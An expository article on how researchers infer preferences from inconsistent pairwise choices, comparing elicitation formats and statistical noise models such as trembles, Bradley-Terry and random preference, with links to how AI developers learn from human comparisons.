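# Inferring human preferences from noisy choices

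## What a choice can and cannot show about a preference

Preference inference means using people's choices to work out what they want. Economists and psychologists have long done this in the laboratory, mostly with small sums of money. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now do it too, to teach their systems which outputs people favor. The data are usually pairwise choices, in which a person picks one of two options. But people often contradict themselves when they answer the same pairwise question twice, so a single answer is evidence about a preference but does not prove it.

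### Preferences and gambles

A preference is a ranking. A person who prefers A to B ranks A above B, and a person who is indifferent ranks them equally. A utility function assigns higher numbers to higher-ranked options. Nobody can observe the ranking or the utility function directly. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed starting from observable choices, treating a person who takes A when B is also available as having revealed a preference for A. This approach, called revealed preference, requires the person to choose consistently. If they take A on Monday and B on Tuesday, with the same options available and nothing else different, the two choices imply opposite rankings, and an observer using this method alone cannot decide between them.

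Much of the experimental work uses gambles, which economists also call lotteries. A gamble is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Take a coin toss that pays $16 on heads and nothing on tails. Its average payout is $8, yet plenty of people would rather have a sure $7, or even a sure $5. Expected utility, the standard theory of such choices, accounts for this by averaging utilities instead of dollars. Suppose that a person's utility for a sum of money is its square root, so that each extra dollar adds a little less than the one before. The toss then has an expected utility of

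½ × √16 + ½ × √0 = 2.

A sure $4 also has a utility of 2, so this person values it exactly as much as the toss. That amount is the person's certainty equivalent for the toss. The person would take a sure $5 over the toss, because √5 is about 2.24, but would take the toss over a sure $3, because √3 is about 1.73. Someone more cautious, whose curve flattens sooner, would have a lower certainty equivalent.

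Expected utility is a core theory, an account of what a person prefers before allowing for variation in their answers. Taken literally, it allows no variation, so the person with the square-root curve should take the $5 every time.

### The same question, asked again

Real people sometimes choose differently when asked the same question again. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Hey and Orme (1994) asked people 100 pairwise questions about gambles on two occasions, and many experimenters have since followed their design. In the usual version, each screen shows two gambles and the person has to pick one. At the end, the experimenter draws one question at random and plays the chosen gamble for real money. Any question could be the one drawn, so people have a reason to take each one seriously.

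Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, ran a version with more repetitions. They showed 103 students in Zurich 37 pairs of gambles, each pair four times, in a random order that kept the repetitions apart. The students learned nothing about their winnings until the end, so no result could have changed their minds along the way. In 18.8% of cases, where a case is one student facing one pair, the four answers were not all the same. Only three students never varied, and half of them varied on six pairs or more. (The 18.8% is a rate over four askings. The chance that a second answer contradicts the first would be lower.)

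People also choose inconsistently when the options are not gambles. A Harvard team asked survey respondents the same two-option question twice in one survey, a few unrelated questions apart, and about 23% of the answers flipped, according to PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23 flip rate*. The two askings were too close together for a change in circumstances to explain the flips.

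Since a person can give either answer, the natural measure for each pair of options is a choice probability, the proportion of times the person, or a group, would pick one option if asked repeatedly. In practice, the experimenter estimates this probability from a handful of answers, so the estimate is rough. Someone who picks A in 7 of 10 repetitions probably has a choice probability around 0.7, but someone who answered by tossing a fair coin would also have about a 17% chance of picking A at least seven times.

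Adding up answers in this way also assumes that they do not depend on one another. Wilcox (2024), in *Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment*, tested part of that assumption on 204 people. Each person chose between the gambles in the same twelve pairs twice, fifty questions apart. Each pair came once after a question where most people would take the riskier gamble, and once after a question where most would take the safer one. If people tend to repeat or alternate their choices, the preceding choice should affect the next one. Wilcox found no significant effect in either direction. The test covers only the immediately preceding choice, and only gambles presented one pair at a time, but it supports treating the answers in such experiments as independent.

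### What lies behind seven out of ten

Suppose a person chooses ten times between a sure $5 (A) and the coin toss for $16 (B), and picks A seven times. If the true probability of choosing A is 0.7, the person's second answer will differ from the first 42% of the time, and four repetitions will include both answers about three times in four. That is a lot of inconsistency by the standard of the Zurich students, and several quite different kinds of people could produce it.

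The person may consistently prefer A but occasionally misjudge a close comparison. With the square-root curve, the toss is worth $4 and the alternative is $5. If the person's estimate of the toss's worth is slightly imprecise, it will sometimes exceed $5, and the person will pick B by mistake. On this account, the person prefers the option they choose most often. The split also gives information about how far apart the options seem to the person, because someone who picked A in 9 of 10 repetitions would presumably see a wider gap.

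There is good evidence that closeness in utility affects how much people's choices vary. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues estimated each student's utility function from 20 other pairs, which the students saw once, and used it to predict behavior on the 37 repeated pairs. Students varied more when the estimated utilities were closer. An earlier experiment had seemed to conflict with this. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) found that people varied their answers almost only on "hard" questions, where neither gamble was clearly better, and argued that differences in expected utility predicted little of the variation. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reexamined those data and found that average payouts differed by at most $7.25 in the hard pairs and at least $15 in the easy pairs. Sorting the pairs into hard and easy had therefore already accounted for most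 of what the utility difference could have explained. This objection looks right, and the Zurich experiment included 30 intermediate pairs to fill the gap.

Calling the three B answers mistakes assumes that they depart from the person's true preference. *Imperfect Perception and Stochastic Choice in Experiments* (Brañas-Garza and Smith, 2023) compares such data with the study of perception, where a person might say which of two lines is longer and sometimes give a different answer to the same pair. The experimenter can count the errors by measuring the lines, but has no comparable way to measure how much someone likes a coin toss.

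Inattention could also explain the same ten answers. Suppose the person always picks A when paying attention and otherwise answers at random. Random answers split evenly, so three Bs imply about six lapses in ten questions. The person still prefers A, but the split now shows only how often their attention lapsed, not how close A and B are. Someone who lapses that often would also turn down a plainly better gamble in about 3 of 10 questions, but people seldom do. In Agranov and Ortoleva's data, answers varied on fewer than 7% of the pairs in which one gamble was better on every count, compared with more than 33% of the hard pairs. Lapses happen, but they cannot account for most of the variation on close pairs.

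A third kind of person makes no errors, but the value they place on the toss may shift with their mood, what they have just been thinking about, or the company they are in. The toss was worth less than $5 to this person in seven of the repetitions and more in the other three, and every answer was correct when they gave it. Such a person has no single "real" preference, unless that means the one they held most often. Timing can help somewhat in telling a shifting preference from an error. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, assume that a person's true preferences stay fixed within a block of trials but may change between blocks. They therefore count contradictions within a block as errors, and a change that persists from one block to the next as a change of preference. If preferences also shift within a block, this method wrongly counts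 those shifts as errors.

Order can matter within a single sitting too. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) showed 308 people the same 15 sets of gambles five times, without feedback. By the last round, 57.5% of them made choices that fitted a single consistent ranking, nearly twice the share in the first. If the three B answers all came early, the person may have been settling on a view of an unfamiliar question, and the later answers deserve more weight than they get in a simple count of 7 in 10.

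Dohmen and Gerasimou also consider the possibility that the person does not care. An indifferent person can pick either option without making an error or changing their mind, and choosing one option 7 times in 10 would not be unusual even if they were flipping a coin. About a quarter of their participants chose consistently through all 75 decisions once the analysis allowed for ties, and roughly half of those were indifferent between at least two different gambles. But indifference can explain too much. In 1959 Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak warned that anyone who treats every contradiction as a tie will find ties everywhere.

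A person may also vary their answers because they want variety. Someone torn between safety and a chance at $16 might prefer a mix of the two to either alone, and so answer A sometimes and B sometimes. When Agranov and Ortoleva told participants that each question would come three times in a row, 71% still varied their answers, and most of those said afterwards that they had done so on purpose. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to mix when an experimenter offers the option. But when they let their students choose a mixture directly, by picking an urn with the desired proportion of balls, the chosen proportions did not match those in the same students' repeated answers. Some people do want to mix, but this is probably not the main source of ordinary inconsistency.

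So far the choices have come from one person, but much choice data comes from asking many people once each. A 7 in 10 split could then come from seven people who firmly prefer the $5 and three who firmly prefer the toss. Ten people who each choose the $5 with probability 0.7 would produce the same tally on average. Asking everyone a second time would separate the two cases, because people with firm preferences would never reverse their choices, while the wavering people would reverse theirs 42% of the time. With only one answer per person, an analyst has to assume something about how people differ, and such assumptions have a poor record. In *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity*, Ballinger and Wilcox (1997) tested several restrictions that researchers had placed on choice probabilities in experiments with gambles. All the restrictions on how people differ failed, and analyses of pooled data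 get much of their power from those restrictions.

### From choice probabilities to a preference

Inferring a preference from choice probabilities, or from estimates of them, requires an assumption about noise. Noise here means the variation in answers to the same question that the person's preference does not explain.

Even concluding that the person prefers A requires an assumption, such as that mistakes are rarer than correct answers. A different person might value the toss at $6, and so prefer it to the $5, but misread the $16 prize as $6 in 7 of 10 repetitions because the screen is badly designed. This person would also pick A seven times. Ten thousand more repetitions on the same screen would give a very precise estimate of the choice probability, 0.7, but would not make it any clearer which option the person prefers.

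The assumption also determines what the analyst should expect if the sure amount drops from $5 to $4.50 for the person with the square-root curve. If the wavering comes from blurred judgment, the options are now closer in value, so A's share should fall below seven in ten and reach one half at $4. If it comes from inattention, A's share should stay at seven in ten until the sure amount reaches $4, then drop abruptly to three in ten. An analyst could tell these explanations apart with answers at several sure amounts, but would have to choose between them on other grounds with answers at only one.

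For a long time, experimenters tended to choose a model of the noise without mentioning it. Hey (2005), in *Why We Should Not Be Silent About Noise*, complained that researchers used analyses that presuppose randomness but rarely discussed where the randomness came from, even though different assumptions about it justify different analyses. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk*, compared five models of the noise combined with different core theories, and concluded that for predicting choices, the model of the noise may matter far more than whether the analyst starts from expected utility or one of its rivals.

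Suppose an AI developer shows ten people two answers to the same request and asks which is better, and seven pick the first. The raters may all consider the first slightly better and differ only through error, some may have skimmed, or they may want different things from an answer. The developer can't tell which from the tally alone, so any score inferred for each answer will depend on which explanation the developer assumes.

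## Choosing how to ask: pairwise choices, prices and ratings

The developer with the seven-to-three split could instead have asked the raters to score each answer out of ten, or to say how much better the first one was. Experimenters who study gambles have the same options, and can also ask people to name a price. The formats differ in how noisy the answers are and in their bias, meaning error that leans consistently in one direction and so does not average out over repeated questions.

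### Why experimenters ask about pairs

Pairwise choice became the usual source of data partly because theories of preference are about pairs. Expected utility ranks one gamble above another, and people answer a pairwise question by giving that ranking. The question is also easy to understand, because people don't have to produce a number or learn a rule. And the experimenter can pay people by giving them what they picked. Someone who prefers a sure $5 to a coin toss for $16 would get the toss if they picked it, so they have no reason to misreport.

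The drawback of pairwise choices is that an analyst learns little from each answer. If a person takes the toss over a sure $3, the toss is worth more than $3 to them, but that could mean $3.10 or $12. Finding their certainty equivalent to within 50 cents would take five questions, each halving the remaining range, even if they never made an error. If they answer the first question wrongly, the search continues in the wrong half of the range, and later answers cannot correct it. Asking for a price would give the figure in one question. Prices also make it easier to compare many gambles, because 56 prices are enough to rank 56 gambles, which form 1,540 possible pairs.

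### Asking for a price

If an experimenter just asks people what a gamble is worth, they have little reason to answer carefully, and someone who hopes to sell may name a high price. Economists therefore use procedures in which the stated price affects whether a trade happens but not how much is paid.

One of these is the second-price auction, in which people bid for the gamble and the highest bidder gets it for the second-highest bid. The person with the square-root curve values the toss at $4. Raising their bid to $6 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between $4 and $6, and then they pay more than the toss is worth to them. Lowering it to $3 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between $3 and $4, and then they miss a bargain, so bidding $4 is best whatever the others do. To get selling prices, the experimenter gives everyone the gamble, and the person who asks the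 least sells it for the second-lowest asking price.

The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, from *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, 1964), replaces the rivals with a random number. In a common version, the person states their certainty equivalent for the toss, and a computer then draws an amount between zero and the top prize, here $16. If the draw is at least as high as the stated sum, the person receives the amount drawn. Otherwise they play the toss. The person again does best by stating their true certainty equivalent, for the same reason as in the auction.

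The reward for precision is small, though. Suppose the same person overstates the value of the toss by a dollar and says $5. This matters only if the draw falls between $4 and $5, which happens one time in sixteen and then costs them 50 cents on average, so the expected loss is about 3 cents. In a pairwise question, choosing the toss over a sure $5 would cost them a dollar.

People may also misunderstand these procedures and treat them as haggling, bidding low to get a good deal or asking high to leave room for negotiation. Many experimenters avoid this with a price list, a table in which every row is a pairwise choice between the gamble and a sure amount that rises from row to row. The row where the person switches to the sure amount gives a range for the certainty equivalent. (When the item for sale is a gamble, the argument that honesty pays itself relies on expected utility, which complicates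 the use of prices to test that theory.)

### When choices and prices disagree

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose one gamble but put a higher price on another, which they wouldn't do if prices and choices measured the same preference. In their experiments, one gamble offered a good chance of a modest prize and the other a small chance of a large prize. Later experimenters have often used a 97% chance of £8 and a 31% chance of £32. Many people choose the £8 gamble but put a higher price on the £32 gamble, which economists call a standard preference reversal. Far fewer people make the non-standard reversal, choosing the £32 gamble but pricing the £8 gamble higher.

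Noise alone would produce some reversals, since a person can slip when choosing or when pricing. The puzzle is that one kind is so much more common. Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, revisits an error model that Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed and then rejected. In this model, a proportion p of people truly prefer the safer gamble. Everyone chooses the wrong gamble with probability r, and ranks the two gambles wrongly by price with probability s. A standard reversal then occurs when someone who prefers the safer gamble makes only a pricing error, or when someone who prefers the riskier gamble makes only a choice error. Working out both kinds of reversal and subtracting gives

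share of standard reversals − share of non-standard reversals = (2p − 1)(s − r).

If people are evenly split between the gambles, or if choosing and pricing are equally error-prone, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common. Even if 70% prefer the safer gamble, and people make errors in 10% of choices and 30% of price rankings, the model implies 21% standard and 13% non-standard reversals, a much smaller imbalance than most experiments find.

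But the model relies on pricing errors being equally likely in both directions, and Braga shows why they may not be. Suppose an inattentive person names a random amount between zero and the gamble's prize, so up to £8 for one gamble and up to £32 for the other. The £32 gamble then gets the higher price 87.5% of the time. People who truly prefer the safer gamble would usually seem to reverse their preference, while people who prefer the riskier one seldom would. This is an extreme case, but it shows that inattention can look like a systematic preference for long shots when the answer scale is longer for one option than for the other.

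Braga also asks whether people's preferences might vary from one decision to the next, with no errors. Some patterns of variation would reproduce the usual imbalance between the two kinds of reversal, but Braga finds them hard to justify. They also don't explain why the two kinds became about equally common in some experiments once people had practice and feedback.

Another explanation, from psychologists, is that people who have to answer in money focus too much on the money in the gamble. This would fit the finding that the imbalance tends to run the other way when experimenters ask for a matching probability instead of a matching price. Whether inattention or the answer scale is to blame, the prices are more suspect than the choices.

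### Measuring noise and bias in the same people

*Noise and Bias in Eliciting Preferences* (Hey, Morone and Schmidt, 2007) compared the formats directly. Its 24 participants attended five sessions on different days in a laboratory at the University of York. They chose between the gambles in each of 28 pairs three times, and could say that they were indifferent. They also priced each of the 56 gambles in three ways, giving a buying price and a selling price in second-price auctions and a certainty equivalent under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism. The gambles paid £0, £10, £30 or £40 with various probabilities. The experimenters paid for one randomly drawn question, as is usual, and participants earned £34.17 on average.

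Hey and colleagues fitted one utility function to all of each person's answers, with the utility of £x equal to (x/40)^r. Someone with r below 1 is cautious, and someone with r equal to 1 cares only about the average payout. The model adds a normally distributed error to the person's certainty equivalents, and the standard deviation of that error, in pounds, measures the noise. The model gives each format its own noise level and allows for bias in prices but not in choices. Two participants answered every question exactly according to the average payout, which left 22 to analyze.

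| Format | Average noise | Median noise | Bias at a stated price of £0 | Bias at a stated price of £40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | 3.587 | 1.70 | zero by assumption | zero by assumption |
| Becker-DeGroot-Marschak | 3.780 | 3.36 | −0.32 | −1.37 |
| Selling price | 4.044 | 3.74 | 3.03 | −1.20 |
| Buying price | 4.410 | 4.88 | 7.97 | 3.74 |

Bias is the estimated true value minus the stated price, so a positive number means people state too little. The paper reports the averages and biases, while the medians come from its estimates for individual participants. Buying prices do worst on every measure, and people bid well below what the gambles seem to be worth to them. Sellers showed no clear tendency to ask too much, although economists had come to expect one.

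An example shows what these noise figures mean in practice. The first participant had a choice noise of £1.435. Suppose that one gamble is truly worth £1 more to this person than another. They pick it unless an error of more than £1 goes the wrong way, and £1 is about 0.70 standard deviations, so

probability of the right answer = Φ(1 ÷ 1.435) = Φ(0.70) ≈ 0.76,

where Φ gives the chance that a normal error falls below a given number of standard deviations. If the true difference is £2, the probability rises to 92%.

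Now suppose the same person prices both gambles under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism. Each price has an error of £2.691, so the difference between the two prices has an error of √2 × 2.691, or about £3.81. A true difference of £1 also shrinks to about 85 pence in this person's prices. The better gamble therefore gets the higher price with probability Φ(0.85 ÷ 3.81), or 59%. This person would need to price each gamble about ten times, with independent errors, and average the prices to match the accuracy of a single choice.

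The averages in the table therefore understate the advantage of choices, because the figure for choices is the error in comparing two gambles and the figure for prices is the error in pricing one. Hey and colleagues compare the formats properly by calculating each participant's probability of a correct answer. With a true difference of £1, the median probability is about 72% for choices and close to 60% for each kind of price. Choices are the most accurate format for 14 of the 22 people. Four of the other eight had r close to 1 and priced the gambles with an error of less than £1.50 in every format. They may have calculated and reported the average payout, which would make their prices unusually precise.

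The average for choices, 3.587, leaves out subject 10, whose estimated choice noise was about £95,958. At that level, the model treats their choices as coin tosses. Including them would raise the average to roughly £4,365, and an average that depends this much on one person isn't very informative. It is also hard to defend excluding this person's choices while keeping their pricing errors in the other averages. Even without subject 10, the average is a poor guide to the typical person, because three other participants with very noisy choices account for more than half the total. But the medians in the table include everyone and still favor choices by about two to one over the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism.

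The statistical support is weaker than the medians might suggest. In tests that leave out subject 10, choices are less noisy than buying prices at the 5% significance level, but less noisy than the other two kinds of price only at the 10% level. The three kinds of price don't differ significantly in noise. With 22 people, this is decent evidence that buying prices are a bad way to measure preferences over gambles, but only suggestive evidence against the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism.

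The assumption that choices are unbiased matters more than the missing subject, because the choices help to fix the utility function against which the model measures the bias in prices. If people lean toward safer gambles when choosing, for reasons unrelated to their preferences, much of that lean would show up as bias in the prices. In a February 2007 draft, Hey and colleagues defended the assumption by saying that people are unlikely to favor the left or the right option as such. In the November 2007 revision, they added that they had estimated a bias for choices and found none that was significant, but they gave no details.

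The February draft also contains an error in its conclusion, which states that buying prices "induce the lowest noise". The draft's results show that they induce the highest, and the November revision corrects the sentence. The journal version, *Noise and bias in eliciting preferences* (Hey, Morone and Schmidt, 2009), adds a second core theory, rank-dependent expected utility, in which people weight probabilities unevenly. It still finds that noise is generally lowest for pairwise choice, but its abstract is more cautious than the 2007 versions and advises using preferences only in the context in which the experimenter elicited them.

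### Prices that depend on the yardstick

Shubatt and Yang (2026) give a reason for that caution in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*. They asked 252 people to value pairs of gambles with the same average payout. One pair was a 2% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $3, and another was an 18% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $27. People used price lists to value the gambles on four yardsticks. On one, they named a sum of money such that a 20% chance of receiving it would be as good as the gamble. Someone with stable preferences should rank the two gambles in a pair the same way on every yardstick, but the typical ranking changed each time.

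| Yardstick | Gamble most people valued more when the chance of $30 was 2% or 4% | Gamble most people valued more when the chance of $30 was 16% or 18% |
|---|---|---|
| A sum of money with a 20% chance | Riskier | Safer |
| A sum of money with a 50% chance | Riskier | Riskier |
| A chance of winning $30 | Safer | Riskier |
| A chance of winning $40 | Safer | Safer |

Ordinary noise cannot explain this. If a person has one true ranking, and each yardstick gives that ranking more than half the time, with independent errors, then two yardsticks should disagree less than half the time. But for the pair with the 2% chance, 66% of people ranked the gambles differently when the yardstick changed from a 20% chance of money to a chance of $30. When it changed from a 50% chance of money to a chance of $40, 73% did.

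Shubatt and Yang attribute the pattern to the difficulty of comparing a gamble with a price. Someone valuing a 30% chance of $10 knows that it is worth less than $10, but may not be sure whether it is worth more than $2. In their model, the person has a range of prices they can't rule out and reports one near the middle, which pulls low values up and high values down. The pull differs between yardsticks because each makes different comparisons hard. The model uses expected utility as its core theory and treats the inconsistency as error. Shubatt and Yang assume that preferences themselves don't change with the question, although they also argue that the leading theories in which preferences do change fail to fit their results.

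They conclude that a single valuation is unreliable, but that the difference between two valuations can still be informative if both require equally hard comparisons. If an experimenter compares the price people give for a simple gamble with the price they give for a complicated one, the difference may reflect the added complexity rather than their preferences.

Pairwise questions can also produce distorted answers, since each row of a price list is itself a pairwise choice. But separate questions about varied pairs at least don't show people a column of prices, where their answers can drift toward the middle. Shubatt and Yang note that people seem to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones, and that this well-known distortion is weaker when people choose directly between gambles.

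### Asking how much better

An experimenter can keep the pairwise choice and also ask how strong the preference is. In one version, people drag a slider further toward an option the more they prefer it. Experimenters have found that when they improve one of two gambles, people report a stronger preference for it, even when nearly everyone was already choosing it and the choices alone would have shown no change.

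The experimenter can pay people for the choice but has no comparable way to reward an honest slider position. People also use the scale differently, so one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". They tend to stop the slider just after the wording on the screen changes. Some push it all the way when one gamble is plainly better in every way, even if the improvement is small, and seem to be reporting how sure they are rather than how much better the gamble is. Strength judgments therefore work best alongside the choices, for comparing the same person's answers to related questions.

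Scores for single items have the same weakness in a worse form. Suppose a strict rater gives two answers from an AI system 3 and 5 out of ten, and a generous rater gives them 7 and 9. They agree about which is better and by how much. But if the strict rater sees only the better answer and the generous rater sees only the worse one, the better answer gets a 5 and the worse one gets a 7. A comparison avoids this because the same person judges both answers on their own scale.

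Machine-learning researchers had similar reasons for choosing comparisons. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on human judgments of short video clips. They asked people which of two clips was better instead of asking for a score, because they found comparisons easier for people to provide in some tasks and just as useful for learning. Comparisons also worked much better than scores in the simulated robot tasks, probably because the scores varied so widely that a model had trouble predicting them. A computer supplied the labels in that test, though, so the result is evidence about which kind of data is easier to fit and doesn't show how much noisier human scores are than human comparisons.

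## Choosing a model of the noise

An experimenter needs a model of the noise to infer preferences from answers in any format. This model is a rule that links what a person prefers to how often they pick each option. Economists and psychologists have proposed several such rules for pairwise choices. All of them assume that people usually pick the option they prefer, but they differ on when and how often people pick the other one.

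Each rule starts from a core theory, which assigns a value V(A) to option A. In the examples here, V(A) is the expected utility of A. P(A) is the probability that the person picks A over B.

### Trembles

David Harless and Colin Camerer used the simplest rule in 1994, when they compared theories of choice under risk by pooling the answers of many people. They assumed that people pick the option they prefer except for a constant probability of making a mistake. A tremble produces the same thing. With probability ω the person answers at random, and otherwise they follow their preference. Half of the random answers happen to be right, so

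P(A) = 1 − ω/2 if the person prefers A, and ω/2 if they prefer B.

In a tremble model, the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how much better one option is than the other. With a tremble large enough to explain a seven-in-ten split, the model would therefore predict that people turn down plainly better gambles far more often than they do. So analysts often add a small tremble to another model instead of using a tremble alone.

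### Additive noise

The additive noise model comes from research on perception. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed that a person comparing two items perceives each with a normally distributed error and picks whichever seems greater at that moment. Hey and Orme applied the idea to gambles. They added a normal error with standard deviation σ to the difference in value, which gives

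P(A) = Φ([V(A) − V(B)] ÷ σ).

The Bradley-Terry model uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons, and AI developers now use it to learn from comparisons of their systems' outputs. Each option has a score, s, and

P(A) = exp(s_A) ÷ [exp(s_A) + exp(s_B)],

which is the same as

ln[P(A) ÷ P(B)] = s_A − s_B.

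The scores are utilities measured in units of noise, so if two people have the same preferences, the one who chooses more erratically will have scores that are closer together.

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived a formula of this kind by assuming that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. Luce's rule gives every option a positive weight and makes the probability of choosing it proportional to that weight. As Wilcox (2008) points out in *Stochastically more risk averse*, any such rule is a logistic model of the difference between the logarithms of the weights. The analyst still has to choose the weights. If they are exponentials of utility, the odds between two options depend on the difference between their utilities. In an influential 2002 experiment, Charles Holt and Susan Laury used powers of utility, so the odds depended on the ratio instead.

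The choice between a normal and a logistic curve makes little difference in the middle of the range. Suppose a person picks A over B 70% of the time, and B over C 70% of the time. Adding the two gaps under the normal curve predicts that the person will pick A over C 85.3% of the time, while the logistic curve predicts 84.5%. An experimenter would need roughly 8,000 repetitions to tell these apart with any confidence.

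Because the gaps add up, A's share against C must be at least 70% here under either curve. Psychologists call this requirement strong stochastic transitivity. If a person picks A over B and B over C at least half the time, they must pick A over C at least as often as they make either of those choices.

The noise doesn't have to be a mistake. Drichoutis and Lusk (2012) note in *Judging statistical models of individual decision making under risk* that the same formula fits a person who knows exactly what they want but responds to influences the analyst cannot observe.

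### One choice rate, several strengths of preference

An analyst who sees a person pick A 70% of the time and uses the Bradley-Terry model will infer a score gap of ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.85. Suppose the analyst also allows for a 10% tremble. The person then follows the Bradley-Terry model nine times in ten and tosses a mental coin the rest of the time, so

0.70 = 0.9 × L + 0.05,

where L is the probability of picking A when the person is paying attention. L comes to about 0.72, and the gap to 0.96. The random answers pulled the choice rate toward one half, so the preference must be somewhat stronger than it looked.

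| How often the person picks A | Score gap, Bradley-Terry | Score gap, Bradley-Terry with a 10% tremble |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.83 |
| 95% | 2.94 | infinite |
| 99% | 4.60 | impossible |

The two models give different results at 95%. With a 10% tremble, random answers alone account for every B, so L has to be 1, which no finite gap can produce. At 99%, the person picks B less often than the tremble alone would cause, so the analyst would have to assume a smaller tremble.

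All these models imply that the person prefers A, but they differ on how strong the preference is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference that shows up 95% of the time is about three and a half times as strong as one that shows up 70% of the time. The normal curve makes it about three times as strong, and the model with a tremble gives no finite ratio. A few more or fewer lapses barely change the estimated gap between close options, but they greatly change the estimated gap between options that are far apart.

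### Random preference

Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, who devised the pricing mechanism, also proposed in 1963 that people might choose without error but from changing preferences. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden revived the idea in 1995. In this model a person draws one utility function from a set each time they choose, and

P(A) = the probability of drawing a utility function that ranks A above B.

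Suppose a person's utility for $x is x^r, where r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.26 and 0.74. The middle value, 0.5, gives the square-root curve. This person prefers the toss for $16 to a sure $5 when r is above about 0.6, which happens 30% of the time, so they also pick the $5 seven times in ten.

The model rules out any choice that none of the functions in the set would support. No value of r in this range makes the toss worth more than about $6.27, so this person would never turn down a sure $7 for the toss. With no limits on the set, an analyst could explain almost anything. In practice, researchers assume a family of curves like this one that runs from more to less cautious.

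Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 2006 which choice probabilities are consistent with drawing expected-utility functions at random. One of their conditions is that mixing both gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, leaves the choice probability unchanged. Under this condition, if the $5 and the toss each became half as likely to pay anything, the person would still pick the safer option 70% of the time. With additive noise, the figure would fall to about 60%, because halving the probabilities also halves the gap in expected utility.

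### Noise that depends on the pair

Additive noise makes it hard to compare people because utility has no natural unit. An analyst can multiply all of a person's utilities by ten without changing their preferences. But this also multiplies the gaps between them by ten, so the model predicts fewer errors unless the analyst also multiplies the noise by ten.

If two people have the same amount of noise, the model can predict that the more cautious one picks the safe option less reliably, although one would expect the opposite. For example, a person with the square-root curve and a more cautious person whose utility is the fourth root of the amount should both prefer a sure $8 to the toss for $16. The utility gap between the two options is 0.83 for the first person and 0.68 for the cautious one. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.45 for both, the model predicts that the first person picks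 the $8 about 97% of the time and the cautious one about 94%.

Wilcox argues that no fixed convention for the units will cure this in every pair as long as the noise is the same for everyone. (The predicted rate can also rise and then fall as a person becomes more cautious, which causes trouble when analysts fit the model.) Wilcox's remedy is contextual utility, which measures the gap against the range of outcomes in the pair:

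P(A) = F(λ × [V(A) − V(B)] ÷ [u(best) − u(worst)]).

Here F is a normal or logistic curve, λ measures how precisely the person chooses, and the best and worst outcomes are those that either gamble could pay. In the example these are $16 and nothing, which gives a range of 4 on the square-root curve and 2 on the fourth-root curve. The gap is 21% of the range for the first person and 34% for the cautious one, who now picks the $8 more often, as a more cautious person should. The idea is that people judge a difference relative to the outcomes in front of them.

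Pavlo Blavatskyy proposed another adjustment, which Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012) describe in *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk*. It measures each gamble against M, the best gamble that is no better than either of them in any respect:

P(A) = φ(V(A) − V(M)) ÷ [φ(V(A) − V(M)) + φ(V(B) − V(M))],

where φ is an increasing function that is zero at zero. If A is better than B in every respect, then M is simply B. The second term in the denominator vanishes, and the person always picks A.

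### When one option is better in every respect

The next table applies five of the models to one person. The square-root curve is this person's core preference, or their middle preference in the random preference model. In every model, they pick the sure $5 over the toss for $16 exactly 70% of the time. Each figure is the predicted share of choices that go to the option named first.

| Question | Tremble | Additive, normal | Bradley-Terry | Contextual, normal | Random preference |
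|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, or a toss for $16 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| $4.50, or a toss for $16 | 70% | 61% | 61% | 61% | 60% |
| $8, or a toss for $16 | 70% | 97% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| $20, or a toss for $64 | 70% | 85% | 84% | 70% | 70% |
| A toss for $16 or 5 cents, or a toss for $16 or nothing | 70% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 100% |

An experimenter who asked only about amounts near $5 could rule out the tremble model but would learn little about the other models. Quadrupling the stakes distinguishes additive noise from contextual utility, because it doubles both the utility gap and the utility range.

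In the last question, anyone who likes money should take the extra 5 cents, whatever their attitude to risk, so the random preference model predicts no errors. The additive noise model predicts errors 40% of the time, because 5 cents adds so little utility. Contextual utility doesn't lower that rate, since the range of outcomes is as wide as before. *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions* (Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues, 2010) uses a similar pair of options to show how far the models can diverge.

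People's behavior is much closer to the random preference prediction. Loomes and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment in which Loomes and Sugden asked 92 people to choose between the gambles in 45 pairs, twice for each pair. In 40 of the pairs, neither gamble was plainly better, and people reversed their choice 18.4% of the time. In the other five, one gamble was better in every respect, usually because it moved a 5% chance from the worst payoff to the best. People picked the worse gamble in only 13 of 920 choices, or 1.4%, even though the difference in average payout was mostly smaller in these five pairs than in the other 40.

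A constant rate of mistakes cannot explain both figures. The rate would have to be at least 10% to explain the reversals, and people would then have made more than 90 mistakes on the five easy pairs. The random preference model explains why mistakes on those pairs were rare, but it predicts none at all without a small tremble of about 3%.

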